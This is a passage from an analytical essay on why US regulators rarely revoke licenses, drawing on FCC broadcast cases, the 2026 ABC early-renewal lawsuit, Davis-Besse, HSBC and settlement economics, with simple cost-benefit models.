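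The FCC also treated RKO much more gently than its policy in 1977 would have allowed. That year, the agency refused to let General Tire pass RKO's stock to its own shareholders, because it believed an owner in trouble should not escape without a loss. Ten years later, after one of its judges had found much worse conduct, the FCC urged RKO to sell. If it had refused to renew the Los Angeles license, RKO would have had only studios and other property to sell there, as in Boston.

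### Comparing the two cases

All four television cases took many years, and the owners kept broadcasting and selling advertising throughout.

| Station | Challenge | Owner left | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| WLBT | 1964 | 1971 | 7 |
| WNAC-TV | 1969 | 1982 | 13 |
| WOR-TV | 1974 | 1987 | 13 |
| KHJ-TV | 1965 | 1988 | 23 |

An owner that expects to lose can therefore still gain a great deal by fighting. One of RKO's rivals complained to the appeals court that "abundant 'due process'" had given RKO years of licenses and income it should not have had. The court agreed that owners in RKO's position had an obvious financial reason to delay.

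These cases moved forward mainly because outsiders pursued them. The United Church of Christ monitored WLBT and appealed twice, at considerable expense and with no prospect of getting the license. RKO's opponents wanted the licenses for themselves and had a lot of money at stake. Fidelity, the "nothing" applicant, received roughly $108 million for a license that it passed straight to Disney. The church had a purer motive, but an agency that depends on outsiders to bring cases will probably get more of them if the outsiders can win something valuable. The financial motive also made RKO's opponents easier to buy off. New England Television was willing to let the FCC clear RKO if New England could buy the Boston station.

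The FCC's staff gave the challengers little help. In the WLBT case, the Broadcast Bureau supported the examiner's decision to renew the license. In the RKO case, the bureau treated the company's misleading 1976 filings as mere legal argument.

The main resistance to removing the licensee came from different institutions in the two cases. The FCC protected Lamar, and a court had to overrule it twice. The FCC also protected RKO until the company's concealment came to light. It then wanted to remove RKO, but the court narrowed the FCC's decision and Congress stopped the agency from taking away one of the most valuable stations. RKO could survive the FCC's hostility for years because it could turn to both.

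The two cases also suggest that the FCC cared more about whether it could trust owners than about how they treated their audiences. It twice renewed the license of WLBT, which was accused of shutting out almost half the people in its area, and in 1968 it was reassured to find no evidence that the station had misled the agency. It moved against RKO mainly for concealing facts. The decisions came 12 years apart, so changes in the agency's membership and in public attitudes may explain some of the contrast.

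Viewers lost very little service in either case. WLBT changed hands overnight with most of its staff in place, and Boston's channel 7 was back on the air within hours. A television station is easy to hand over because a new owner can take over the channel and often the staff and studios. Fear of leaving viewers without a station can't explain why removing RKO took so long, though the FCC used that argument to justify its first renewal for Lamar.

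Lamar was treated more harshly than RKO, even though nobody ever formally found Lamar unfit. It lost the license to its only television station and had nothing comparable to sell. An FCC judge called RKO's dishonesty the worst in the agency's history, yet RKO was able to sell 15 of its 16 stations. RKO owned more stations and could afford a longer fight, and by the end the FCC preferred a quick sale to years of further appeals.

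## Hearings, court review and the risk of losing

Lamar kept WLBT for seven years after the 1964 challenge, and RKO kept its Los Angeles television station for 23. Hearings, agency reviews and appeals took up much of that time. Federal law guarantees licensees these steps before they permanently lose a license.

### The steps to a revocation

The general rule for federal agencies is 5 U.S.C. 558(c), a part of the Administrative Procedure Act that FindLaw's *5 U.S.C. § 558* reproduces. Combined with an agency's own statute, it usually leads to a sequence like this:

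1. The agency tells the licensee in writing which facts or conduct might justify revocation.
2. The licensee gets a chance to show that it is obeying the law, or to start obeying it.
3. The agency opens a formal case with an order that lists the issues.
4. An administrative law judge, or at the NRC often a three-member board, hears evidence and writes a decision.
5. The heads of the agency review that decision and can overrule it, as the FCC's commissioners did in the WHDH case.
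6. The licensee can appeal to a federal appeals court, and then ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

The hearing alone can take "months or years", according to FCC commissioner Gomez (2026) in the statement *FCC's Egregious Assault on the First Amendment Will Fail*. The Comptroller's suit to dissolve a national bank, by contrast, starts in court.

An ordinary violator that uses the chance to comply and fixes the problem quickly can leave the agency with no case. Because of this rule, companies correct many violations that could otherwise have led to revocation.

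But section 558(c) lets the agency skip the warning and the chance to comply if the violation was willful, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. These exceptions don't remove the licensee's right to a hearing under other laws, though they can change its timing. The NRC, for example, can shut down a dangerous reactor before holding the hearing.

The second-chance rule therefore does little to explain why regulators are lenient toward the worst violators. RKO concealed facts from the FCC, and Rabobank concealed a report from its examiners. A regulator could reasonably have called either violation willful and gone straight to a formal case. The rule may matter more when it is unclear whether a violation was willful, as at Palisades, where the NRC and Entergy never agreed on whether a security manager had broken the rules on purpose.

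### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof normally falls on the agency in a revocation case and on the licensee in a renewal case, which is why the FCC preferred to wait for renewals.

In a renewal hearing, the Communications Act puts the burden of proof on the applicant, except on issues that an opponent has raised, where the FCC decides who carries it. (In the WLBT hearing, the FCC put it on the church.) Gomez's statement that the FCC bears the burden "at every stage" seems to conflict with the Act. The FCC's lawyers took the opposite view from Gomez in *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss, Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Relief* (2026), filed that September, where they complained that a broadcaster was trying to escape "the burdens of proving their case in administrative proceedings".

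Renewal has a drawback for the regulator, however. Section 558(c) also keeps a license in force while a timely renewal application is pending, however long that takes. The application for Indian Point 1 was still pending after 26 years.

Broadcasters also keep their licenses through any court review, so a station can operate for years after the FCC refuses to renew its license. A mid-term revocation is harder for the FCC to win but takes effect sooner, because the owner has no such guarantee and has to ask the agency or a court to postpone the order. Roger Wahl took WQZS off the air as soon as the commissioners upheld the revocation.

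### What delay is worth

Suppose a licensee does $50 million of harm a year and would operate for another 12 years if it kept its license. Removing it today would prevent $600 million of harm. If the case takes seven years, as it did for WLBT, $350 million of harm happens before the licensee leaves, and removal prevents only $250 million.

The agency might also lose. The last column below shows the average result if it has an even chance of winning.

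| Length of the case | Harm prevented if the agency wins | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $550 million | $275 million |
| 3 years | $450 million | $225 million |
| 7 years | $250 million | $125 million |
| 10 years | $100 million | $50 million |

On these figures, a weaker remedy that started today would do as much good as a revocation certain to take effect in seven years if it stopped 42% of the harm. If the revocation had a 50% chance of succeeding, the weaker remedy would need to stop only 21%. Even a regulator that cared only about preventing harm could therefore have a good reason not to seek revocation.

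The example probably overstates the harm from delay, because owners tend to behave better while a regulator is deciding whether they can keep their licenses, as Lamar did after the church's challenge. But better behavior also makes taking the license away look less necessary by the time the case ends.

If a license brings its owner $30 million a year in profit, seven years of delay are worth $210 million before legal costs. The highest 1975 estimate of the cost of defending a broadcast license was $1.5 million, which is far less even after adjusting for inflation, so an owner of this size has a strong financial reason to fight.

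Delay also changes who decides the case and what they can find out. FCC and NRC commissioners serve five-year terms, so everyone who voted to start a seven-year case may have left before it ends. Staff who know the file retire or change jobs, and evidence disappears, as it had by the time of the WLBT hearing. The law can also change, as when Congress changed it to save RKO's New York television license.

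Hearings, court review and the risk of losing are weaker explanations for why licenses are rarely revoked when the regulator can stop the harm while the case is running. The NRC shut down five plants in 1979 without revoking any owner's license, so a reactor owner that drags out a fight over its license may be unable to sell electricity in the meantime. Slow procedure explains the FCC's caution much better, because the FCC has no routine way to take a station off the air while the owner's case is pending.

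### The ABC dispute

In 2026 the FCC tried to use the renewal process against one of the country's largest broadcasters. It ordered eight television stations owned by Disney's ABC network to apply for renewal years early. Disney sued, and a federal judge stopped the review.

The FCC's account begins in March 2025, when its chairman, Brendan Carr, told Disney that the agency was investigating reports that the company had considered race and gender in hiring, promotion and pay. Disney answered a first set of questions that year and a second set on April 21, 2026. FCC staff found the second response inadequate, partly because they wanted documents from other parts of Disney as well as its stations.

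A week later, on April 28, the FCC ordered the eight stations to apply for renewal within 30 days. It relied on a rule that lets it demand an early application when it considers one "essential to the proper conduct of a hearing or investigation". CBS News' *Disney and ABC sue FCC over early license renewals* reported that the licenses still had two to five years to run.

Disney gives a different account. In its complaint, ABC (2026) pointed out that the order came the day after President Trump objected to remarks by Jimmy Kimmel, the host of an ABC late-night show. Trump had called for Kimmel's firing. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press also thought the circumstances suggested that the FCC was targeting ABC for content the administration disliked. Gomez called the order unprecedented, although the day before, the FCC had ordered another broadcaster, Bridge News, to apply early.

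Early renewal let the FCC act before 2028, when the first of these renewals would normally have come up, and put the burden on the stations to show that they deserved their licenses. TechFreedom's *TF Opposition to Petitions to Deny ABC Renewal* (2026) argued that if the agency had evidence of discrimination, it should bring an ordinary enforcement case instead. In such a case, the FCC would probably have had to prove its accusations.

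The FCC also described early renewal in two different ways. On May 28, the day the stations applied, it sent all broadcasters a notice about their duties. The notice listed early renewal, along with fines and short renewals, among the steps the FCC may take when it finds that a broadcaster has failed to serve the public interest (FCC, 2026). In court, the FCC called early renewal an investigative step and said it had reached no conclusion about Disney.

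Six groups or individuals filed petitions against the renewals. The FCC also received more than 150,000 short comments, mostly in favor of ABC, after the stations ran commercials with a code that took viewers to the agency's website. Viewers in the WLBT case needed a court ruling before they could take part, whereas a large station can now use its own airtime to recruit supporters.

#### The lawsuit

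Disney, ABC and the stations sued on August 18. They told the court that the FCC could order a hearing on the stations' "right to exist" at "any moment" (Tayloe, 2026, *Disney Asks Federal Court to Block FCC Early Renewal Proceeding*). Judge Loren AliKhan told the FCC to notify the court the same day if it ordered a hearing. Two days later she added that the parties would then have to appear the next business day to argue over an emergency order.

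The FCC made three main arguments:

- Congress had given appeals courts the sole power to review FCC orders, so a trial judge could not hear the case.
- The agency had ordered early renewal because Disney was not cooperating with the investigation, and would have done so whatever ABC broadcast.
- ABC was not suffering serious harm, because its licenses would stay in force through any hearing and any appeal.

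The last argument was largely right about money, since the stations could keep selling advertising. But at a hearing in October, a lawyer for ABC compared the wait to the network sitting with its "head on a guillotine", according to CBS News' *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review*.

According to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026), ABC said it had already changed its programming under pressure. It put Kimmel's interview with Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico on YouTube instead of television. *The View*, a daytime talk show, stopped inviting candidates in the months before the fall elections. The network also streamed a presidential address in July that it said it would otherwise not have carried.

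At the October hearing, AliKhan let both sides file extra briefs on what other tools the FCC had to make Disney hand over documents, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*. The subject was awkward for the FCC because early renewal was hardly essential to the investigation if the agency could get the documents another way.

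#### The ruling

On November 25 AliKhan wrote that "this is not a close case" and blocked the early review with a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the lawsuit continues.

She found that ABC was likely to prove that the FCC was punishing it for speech that the First Amendment protects. Her main evidence was public statements by President Trump and FCC chairman Carr. She counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licenses, and concluded that Carr had treated Trump's words as "marching orders".

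AliKhan also rejected the FCC's argument that the court had to wait until the agency had actually refused a renewal, reasoning that an early review ordered in retaliation was unlawful in itself. She called the possible loss of the licenses an "existential" penalty and thought the risk was enough to make a broadcaster of "ordinary firmness" watch what it said. She refused to dismiss the case, although the FCC argued that she had no power to hear it.

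ABC also asked for an order barring any formal or informal attempt to influence its editorial decisions through threats. AliKhan refused because ABC had not specified what those future threats might be (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*). The FCC can therefore still investigate Disney's hiring, and Carr can still criticize the network.

The FCC called the part of the decision in ABC's favor "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law" and said it expected to win in the end. It does not seem to have appealed by early December. If it appeals, its best argument is probably about which court should have heard the case. In 1984 the D.C. Circuit ruled that appeals courts' exclusive power to review an agency's orders can apply even before the agency makes a final decision. The evidence of retaliation would be harder to overcome, since much of it consists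 of the officials' own words.

A court can act quickly to keep things as they are, but removing an owner requires the whole sequence of hearings and appeals. Disney stopped the FCC 99 days after filing its lawsuit, while the church needed seven years to get Lamar out of WLBT.

Hearings and appeals protect licensees from political retaliation, so the delays they cause don't by themselves show that the protections are too strong. Without them, the FCC might have been able to take eight stations from a network whose jokes annoyed the president. But they also slowed the removal of an owner that had served a segregationist cause. At the start of a case, nobody has established whether the regulator is pursuing a real offender or a critic, so it is hard to write rules that speed up only the justified cases.

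ABC needed both protected speech and strong evidence that officials wanted to punish it, so its case is not a general defense against revocation. A reactor owner accused of neglecting its pumps would normally have neither. But many large companies criticize the government, and if an official publicly attacks one of them, that company could make a similar argument.

A regulator that loses also weakens its later threats. *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (Commander, 2026) reports that Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, called the FCC a "paper tiger" after the ruling and urged other broadcasters to resist. The FCC's weak case against ABC may encourage owners to fight stronger ones. Officials who foresee this have a reason to avoid revocation cases unless they are very confident of winning. Such confidence is hard to reach, since even in RKO the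 court rejected most of the FCC's reasons.

### Fines and presidential control

A regulator that cannot easily revoke a license usually relies on fines, but fines have become legally riskier too. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that a person accused of securities fraud has a right to a jury trial before the SEC can fine them. By December 2025 appeals courts disagreed about whether the FCC's system of fines was constitutional (Congressional Research Service, *The Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) Authority Over Broadcasters' Programming*, 2025).

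Appeals courts disagreed over FCC fines against phone companies. The Fifth Circuit threw out AT&T's fine because the agency had decided the company's guilt without a jury. The Second Circuit and the D.C. Circuit upheld similar fines against Verizon and T-Mobile, reasoning that a company could refuse to pay and get a jury trial when the government sued to collect. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear the dispute.

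If an agency needs a jury for every contested fine, fines become slower and more expensive to impose, and revocation becomes more attractive by comparison. *Jarkesy* concerned money penalties, and judges have traditionally given agencies more freedom over licenses that the government itself grants. But few regulators would replace a $60,000 fine with an attempt to revoke a license that a whole business depends on. They would more likely use short renewals, new license conditions or negotiated promises. Revocation could even become rarer if fines are harder to impose, because a licensee with little to fear from a fine has less reason to cooperate early on, and the regulator then has to build its case with little help.

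In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several independent agencies while their lawsuits continued. Trump also dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, that June. In December the Court heard arguments on whether Congress can protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from being fired over policy. The FCC's commissioners already had weak protection, because the Communications Act does not explicitly limit the president's power to remove them.

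A president who can fire commissioners can press them to pursue revocation or to leave a license alone. Most presidents would rather not be blamed for closing a large employer, so White House control would probably protect most big licensees, though not companies the president dislikes. Revocation might then depend more on who owned the business than on how serious the violation was.

Such cases also become easier to attack in court as a president gains more control over the regulator, because the licensee can more easily cite the president's remarks as evidence of the regulator's motives, even when the violation is real. AliKhan, for example, used Trump's statements to explain Carr's decision.

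## The harm that closure does to others

Even a regulator that could win every case quickly would have a reason not to revoke some licenses, because closing a large business hurts people who broke no rules. Depositors may lose access to their money for a while, and households may pay more for electricity. Officials often cite such harm to explain why they were lenient. Sometimes they are right, but people easily confuse this harm with two other consequences of revocation that deserve much less weight.

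### Three costs of revoking a license

Stranded cost is money an owner has invested in a plant or business and cannot recover if it loses its license. Third-party harm is the damage that closure does to everyone else, such as customers, depositors, workers and creditors. Revocation can also embarrass the regulator, which may have to explain why it trusted the company for so long and face angry members of Congress.

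A regulator that acts in the public interest should count third-party harm in full. It should ignore stranded cost, because that money is gone whether or not the business closes. Suppose a reactor costs $200 million a year to run, and replacing its electricity would cost $260 million a year. Closing the reactor would cost society $60 million a year, whether the owner spent $1 billion or $5 billion to build it.

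Some of the $60 million may reach customers through higher bills, and that part would be harm to third parties. The rest is profit the owner loses. A regulator has good reasons to leave that profit out, although an economist adding up everyone's losses would include it. The owner accepted the rules in exchange for the license and could usually have kept the profit by obeying them. Counting the profit would also give the most protection to the most profitable violators.

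Congress seems to have taken this view of banks. The factors that the Comptroller must weigh after a money-laundering conviction include the local community's need for banking services but not the shareholders' losses. Federal prosecutors, however, consider harm to shareholders when deciding whether to charge a company.

Owners' losses might deserve some weight because they affect investment. If investors think a regulator might close a $5 billion plant over a minor violation, they will demand higher returns, and customers will eventually pay for them. But a regulator can avoid most of this harm by revoking licenses only for serious violations.

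An agency's embarrassment shouldn't count either, unless it leads to public harm. An agency that loses a big case may find other licensees harder to control, as FCC commissioner Gomez suggested after the ABC ruling, and the public suffers if those licensees misbehave. It is hard to tell whether an official acted out of concern for customers, the owner or the agency's reputation, because all three favor leniency and concern for customers sounds much better than the other two.

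### When revocation is worth it

A simple test uses four quantities:

- q is the chance that the revocation order survives review.
- B is the harm that revocation would prevent beyond what the best lesser sanction would prevent.
- C is the third-party harm that closure would cause.
- L is the agency's cost of litigating.

Revoking a license is worthwhile only if q(B − C) is greater than L. The regulator's chance of winning, q, multiplies C as well as B because a business that wins its case stays open, so its customers lose nothing. This assumes the business keeps operating until the case is over, as a broadcaster usually does.

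Suppose the agency has an even chance of winning, B is $400 million, C is $300 million and L is $20 million. The expected benefit is 0.5 × ($400 million − $300 million), or $50 million. Subtracting the cost of litigating leaves a net gain of $30 million. The other rows below change one or two of these numbers.

| Case | q | B | C | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.5 | $400 million | $300 million | $30 million |
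| More third-party harm | 0.5 | $400 million | $380 million | −$10 million |
| More third-party harm, stronger legal case | 0.9 | $400 million | $380 million | −$2 million |
| Better lesser sanction | 0.5 | $320 million | $300 million | −$10 million |

Once C rises to $380 million, even an agency that was certain to win would only break even. If C is larger than B, revocation does more harm than good no matter how strong the agency's case is. Third-party harm can therefore explain leniency in cases where the agency had little to fear from hearings and courts.

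The last row shows what happens when a lesser sanction improves. If a new kind of restriction prevents another $80 million of harm, B falls by $80 million and revocation is no longer worthwhile. The NRC can keep a reactor shut until the owner has fixed it, which prevents most of the harm that revocation would, so B is probably small for most reactors. (Delay lowers B too, because the harm continues while the case is running.)

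C depends mainly on whether someone else can serve the customers. It was close to zero for Boston's television viewers in 1972, when WCVB started broadcasting the day WHDH stopped. It was fairly small for the depositors of Republic Bank, because Fulton Bank took over their accounts.

Regulators don't seem to do this arithmetic openly, and they could only guess at several of the numbers. But there are unusually good records of what officials considered in two decisions, one about a temporary shutdown of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and the other about a criminal case against the bank HSBC.

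### Davis-Besse

In August 2001 the NRC warned reactor owners about cracks in the nozzles that carry control rod equipment through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack ran around a nozzle, pressure inside the vessel could eject the nozzle, and cooling water would escape through the hole. The NRC wanted the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait.

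FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the end of March, when it planned to refuel the reactor. According to NIRS, an antinuclear group, inspectors had already found cracks at every other US plant like Davis-Besse.

NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down by December 31, and the agency's top staff official and its lawyers agreed to it. On November 21 the director of the NRC's reactor office sent the draft to the commissioners. Eight days later the director decided that the plant could run until February 16 if FirstEnergy took extra precautions, and the NRC never issued the order.

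The NRC's independent Inspector General criticized the decision in a report on December 30, 2002, concluding that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The Inspector General also concluded that the NRC seemed to want "absolute proof" of a safety problem before it would shut a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance that the plant was safe should have been enough.

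Nine days later the NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, rejected most of the Inspector General's findings on behalf of all the commissioners. His main arguments were:

- The staff's experts had unanimously agreed that there was no significant safety concern about running until February 16. The NRC considers the burden on owners only after it is satisfied about safety.
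- The NRC had always been willing to accept a later date from an owner who could justify one.
- The cracks that FirstEnergy eventually found were within the range that the staff had predicted.
- The draft order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy could not justify waiting.

The director had given investigators a different account of the order, claiming never to have intended to issue it because the NRC lacked a legal basis. Meserve replied that no senior staff member remembered the director raising such doubts, but conceded that the staff should have recorded the reasons for the decision sooner. The NRC published its safety evaluation in December 2002, a year after it had allowed the plant to keep running.

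During the inspection, on March 7, 2002, FirstEnergy discovered what GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called a "pineapple-sized cavity" in the vessel's lid. Boric acid had leaked from three cracked nozzles and eaten through the carbon steel, normally 165 millimeters thick. Only 6.35 millimeters of stainless steel remained at that spot, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. GAO considered it the most serious safety issue at a US commercial reactor since Three Mile Island.

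Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) reports that the NRC maintained it would have shut the plant immediately if it had known about the hole. The agency also partly blamed FirstEnergy. NRC (2004) told GAO that the company's answers to the 2001 warning did not match what an agency task force later learned, and that the hole might have been found a few months sooner if the answers had been accurate.

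Meserve called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by damage that the staff did not know about. He had a point, but inspections are meant to find unknown damage. If FirstEnergy had shut the reactor at the end of December, it would probably have found the cavity several weeks earlier.

The delay lasted 47 days. At the illustrative price of $30 per megawatt-hour used earlier, a 1,000-megawatt reactor generates about $34 million of electricity in that time. FirstEnergy probably saved less than that by waiting, because it had to shut the reactor down for the inspection and refueling anyway.

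Harm to third parties seems to have played little part. Neither the Inspector General's five findings nor Meserve's reply mentions a risk that Ohio would run short of power. The argument was about the financial cost to the owner, which is the cost a regulator has least reason to consider. The NRC could consider it because one of its official goals at the time was to reduce "unnecessary regulatory burden".

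Even if the staff put safety first, as Meserve insisted, they could easily estimate the cost of 47 days of lost sales but not the danger, which depended on the condition of metal that nobody had properly examined. Much of the information about it came from FirstEnergy. The NRC therefore underestimated B, the harm that a shutdown might prevent. Other regulators are likely to make the same mistake when the owner controls the evidence.

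### HSBC

HSBC's case raised a much more serious question about harm to others. Between 2006 and 2010 its US bank let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million. It also failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican affiliate. In December 2012 the company admitted to these failures and to violating US sanctions, agreed to pay about $1.92 billion and signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement.

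*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, is the fullest account of why prosecutors did not seek a conviction. It is based on internal Treasury Department emails. The committee never adopted the report, but no member published a dissent, according to Gulf News' *Some banks are too big even for US Justice Department*.

By early September 2012, the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended seeking a guilty plea from HSBC to criminal violations of the Bank Secrecy Act. Such a plea would have allowed, but not required, a hearing on the bank's charter. Some prosecutors saw the charge as a good compromise between a settlement and a money-laundering indictment, according to Transcend Media Service's *HSBC to Pay $1.92 Billion to Settle Charges of Money Laundering*.

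On September 10 George Osborne, the UK's finance minister, warned the chairman of the Federal Reserve that prosecuting a bank as important as HSBC could spread financial trouble to other banks. The next day, the US agencies discussed the case on a call with the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's bank regulator. Staff from the Comptroller's office said they could not rule out a charter hearing. The FSA replied that even the threat of losing the charter "could result in a global financial disaster".

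Prosecutors then stopped joining the agencies' weekly calls. On November 7, Attorney General Eric Holder met HSBC executives and offered the deferred prosecution agreement. The next morning, a Treasury lawyer told colleagues that a guilty plea would probably have had serious consequences for the bank, including a charter hearing.

The House Financial Services Committee's staff concluded that Holder and other leaders had overruled the money-laundering section because they feared for the financial system. The emails support that conclusion, but they mostly show what Treasury officials had heard about the decision. The Justice Department had not given the committee any of its own records.

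Holder's testimony is stronger evidence. In March 2013 he told a Senate committee that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because a criminal charge might hurt the national or even the world economy. After widespread criticism, he told a House committee in May that people had misconstrued this remark and that "banks are not too big to jail". He still acknowledged that prosecutors consider the effect on innocent people.

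Lanny Breuer, who ran the department's Criminal Division, defended that practice. Shortly before the HSBC settlement, he argued that a responsible prosecutor should ask regulators and experts whether a case would hurt employees and other companies that had nothing to do with the crime. When he announced the settlement, he insisted that the bank was being "held accountable" (*Assistant Attorney General Lanny A. Breuer Speaks at the HSBC Press Conference*). The government also kept the right to prosecute HSBC if it broke the agreement.

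Breuer reasonably wanted to know how much a criminal case would harm third parties, but nobody seems to have had a good estimate. David Cohen, a senior Treasury official, testified that prosecutors had asked his department what a case might do to the financial system. Treasury answered that it could not offer a meaningful assessment.

The most alarming predictions came from British officials, who had an interest in protecting a British bank. In his letter, Osborne also suggested that US authorities were demanding larger settlements from British banks than from American ones. According to a Treasury memo, Dan Tarullo, a Federal Reserve governor, thought the FSA was taking a "light touch approach at industry's request".

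The FSA could still have been right about the risk. If the mere threat of revocation makes depositors and other banks withdraw their money, the third-party harm happens even when the regulator loses the case or is lenient. The chance of winning then applies only to B, and the test becomes much harder to pass. The original example becomes 0.5 × $400 million − $300 million − $20 million, a loss of $120 million instead of a gain of $30 million.

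A few weeks earlier, New York had threatened to revoke the license of another British bank, Standard Chartered, without causing a global disaster. On August 6, 2012, the state's financial regulator accused the bank of illegally processing at least $250 billion in transactions with Iran, and the bank settled eight days later. HSBC was more important to the financial system and its case might have dragged on longer, so the comparison isn't decisive, but it is a reason to doubt that a public threat to a large bank's license would always be catastrophic.

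Prosecutors might also have found a charge that did not endanger the charter, as they later did for Rabobank and TD. The risk of a charter hearing therefore better explains why they avoided some charges than why they sought no conviction at all. They may also have worried that a conviction could force some investors, such as pension funds, to stop dealing with the bank.

### Notices of enforcement discretion

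Forbearance is a regulator's decision not to use one of its powers against a known violation or weakness. The Davis-Besse and HSBC decisions were unusual and controversial, but the NRC also has a routine form of forbearance that attracts little attention.

A reactor's license limits how long the plant may run while certain safety equipment is out of service. Suppose a backup pump breaks and the license gives the owner 72 hours to repair it, but after 70 hours the owner realizes the job will take 80. Without permission to continue, the owner has to start shutting down the reactor at hour 72, even though the pump will be fixed eight hours later. The NRC can give that permission by issuing a notice of enforcement discretion, a written promise not to enforce the limit for a short time.

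This can be safer than strict enforcement, because shutting down a reactor stresses equipment and gives operators more chances to make mistakes. It also avoids taking a large power plant off the grid, perhaps during a heat wave, for little benefit. In the test's terms, B is tiny or even negative, and C may be large.

The NRC's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* lists 16 notices from 2020 up to early December 2025: one in 2020, two in 2021, four in 2022, two in 2023, five in 2024 and two in 2025. More than 90 reactors are in operation, and a few notices covered two reactors each, so at this rate the average reactor would receive one about every 30 years. The NRC used to issue them much more often, with 20 in 2003.

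Davis-Besse received one in December 2022, more than two decades after the argument over its nozzles.

The NRC doesn't always agree. Wolf Creek, a plant in Kansas, received notices in January and June 2013, but the agency denied it another that October. Only one other entry since 2000 is marked as denied. Owners may not make a formal request when they expect it to fail, so the small number of denials doesn't necessarily mean the NRC approves almost everything.

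These notices are easier to defend than the 2001 decision on Davis-Besse, even though both let a plant keep running. A notice covers a specific, known problem and appears on a public list that critics can check. At Davis-Besse, the NRC did not know how bad the problem was and took a year to publish its reasoning.

### Does forbearance make licensees too costly to close?

Leniency makes sense when closure would hurt the public more than the violation does, and it may also encourage honesty. The NRC was probably right to shut down five plants in 1979 after Beaver Valley's staff reported an error, but if owners expected a shutdown after every report, they would have less reason to look for problems. Even Public Citizen, which criticized the HSBC settlement, accepted that the Justice Department had not necessarily acted irrationally.

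The main objection is to what other companies would learn. Public Citizen argued that a smaller bank would presumably not have received the same treatment. If that is true, a company can protect itself from revocation by making sure that many people would suffer if it closed.

In the original example, revocation stops being worthwhile once C reaches $360 million. If closure would cause $300 million of third-party harm, the owner could protect itself from revocation by raising that harm to $360 million. If the license is worth $500 million to the owner and the regulator has an even chance of winning, this protection is worth up to $250 million. The owner could raise the harm, possibly without breaking any rule, by signing up more customers who have no good alternative or by making it harder for customers to switch to a competitor.

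The problem would be worse if regulators counted stranded cost, because an owner could then make its license safer by spending more on the plant, whether or not anyone depended on it.

There is little direct evidence that companies do this deliberately. HSBC had ordinary commercial reasons to become large, as do most banks and power companies. Forbearance more plausibly affects companies that are already large. They may spend less on following the rules, or bargain harder after they are caught, if they think closing them would do too much harm for the regulator to order it.

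HSBC did bargain successfully. Holder's offer was supposed to be "take-it-or-leave-it" and final by November 14, but negotiations continued into December. Under the first draft, an executive with a failing compliance score would have lost the whole year's bonus. The final agreement made that penalty optional and limited it to senior executives, according to the House Financial Services Committee's staff.

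A regulator can correct for part of this problem by counting deterrence. B should include the harm that other licensees avoid doing because they saw someone lose a license. In the version of the example where C is $380 million, revocation produces a net loss of $10 million. If it would also deter $100 million of harm elsewhere, B rises to $500 million and revocation produces a net gain of $40 million. But officials are likely to give deterrence too little weight, because it is hard to measure and its benefits come later, whereas the customers of a closed business complain immediately.

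Regulators can also reduce C by lining up a replacement before they close anything, as the FDIC often does for failing banks. In the HSBC discussions, the FSA wanted every agency to have contingency plans before any guilty plea, which suggests that the plans did not yet exist. Preparing them would have been difficult for a bank of that size, but without them, prosecutors had to choose a penalty while guessing how much damage a conviction would do.

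## Settlement, sale and surrender

HSBC's case ended in an agreement, as most serious cases do. A licensee usually has far more to lose from revocation than the regulator has to gain, so both can be better off settling than fighting.

### The bargaining range

Let V be what the licensee would lose if its license were revoked, and K its legal costs. As in the revocation test, q is the chance that the order survives review. A licensee that contests the order loses qV + K on average, so it will pay up to that amount to settle. The regulator will accept any settlement worth more to it than its expected gain from continuing the case.

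Suppose V is $1 billion, q is 0.5 and K is $20 million. The licensee will pay up to $520 million. If the regulator expects to gain $30 million by continuing the case, as in the original example of the revocation test, any deal between $30 million and $520 million would suit both.

The range is this wide because the license is worth much more to its owner than its removal is worth to the public. Removal is worth B − C, which is $100 million in the example, or a tenth of V. A deal is possible whenever V is larger than B − C. It may be possible even when V is somewhat smaller, because settling saves both sides' legal costs.

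The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Both sides agree on q.
- Both care only about the average result. A company that depends on a single license would probably pay extra to avoid the risk.
- V leaves out the profits that the licensee would earn while the case was running.
- The deal includes the best lesser sanction, because the regulator's $30 million is what revocation would add to that.
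- The regulator values a dollar of penalty at a dollar.

The last assumption is doubtful, since an agency often cannot keep the fines it collects. A regulator that valued each dollar at five cents would want at least $600 million to give up a gain of $30 million, which is more than the licensee would pay. But it could ask for something it values more, such as repairs or an outside monitor. This may be one reason the NRC's mediated orders consist almost entirely of promises.

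The threat must also be credible, meaning that the regulator would be better off carrying it out than dropping it if the licensee refused to give way. In the version of the example with more third-party harm, the regulator expects to lose $10 million by carrying out the threat. A licensee that knew this could refuse to pay anything. In practice, the licensee can rarely be sure, and a regulator may carry out a threat at a loss so that other licensees take later threats seriously.

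### When bargaining fails

The two sides may disagree about q. Suppose the regulator thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, while the licensee thinks the chance is 4%. The regulator then expects to gain $70 million by continuing the case, but the licensee will pay at most $60 million to settle. When V is $1 billion, only a disagreement about this extreme prevents a deal. If the license were worth only $100 million, a gap of just over 40 percentage points would prevent one.

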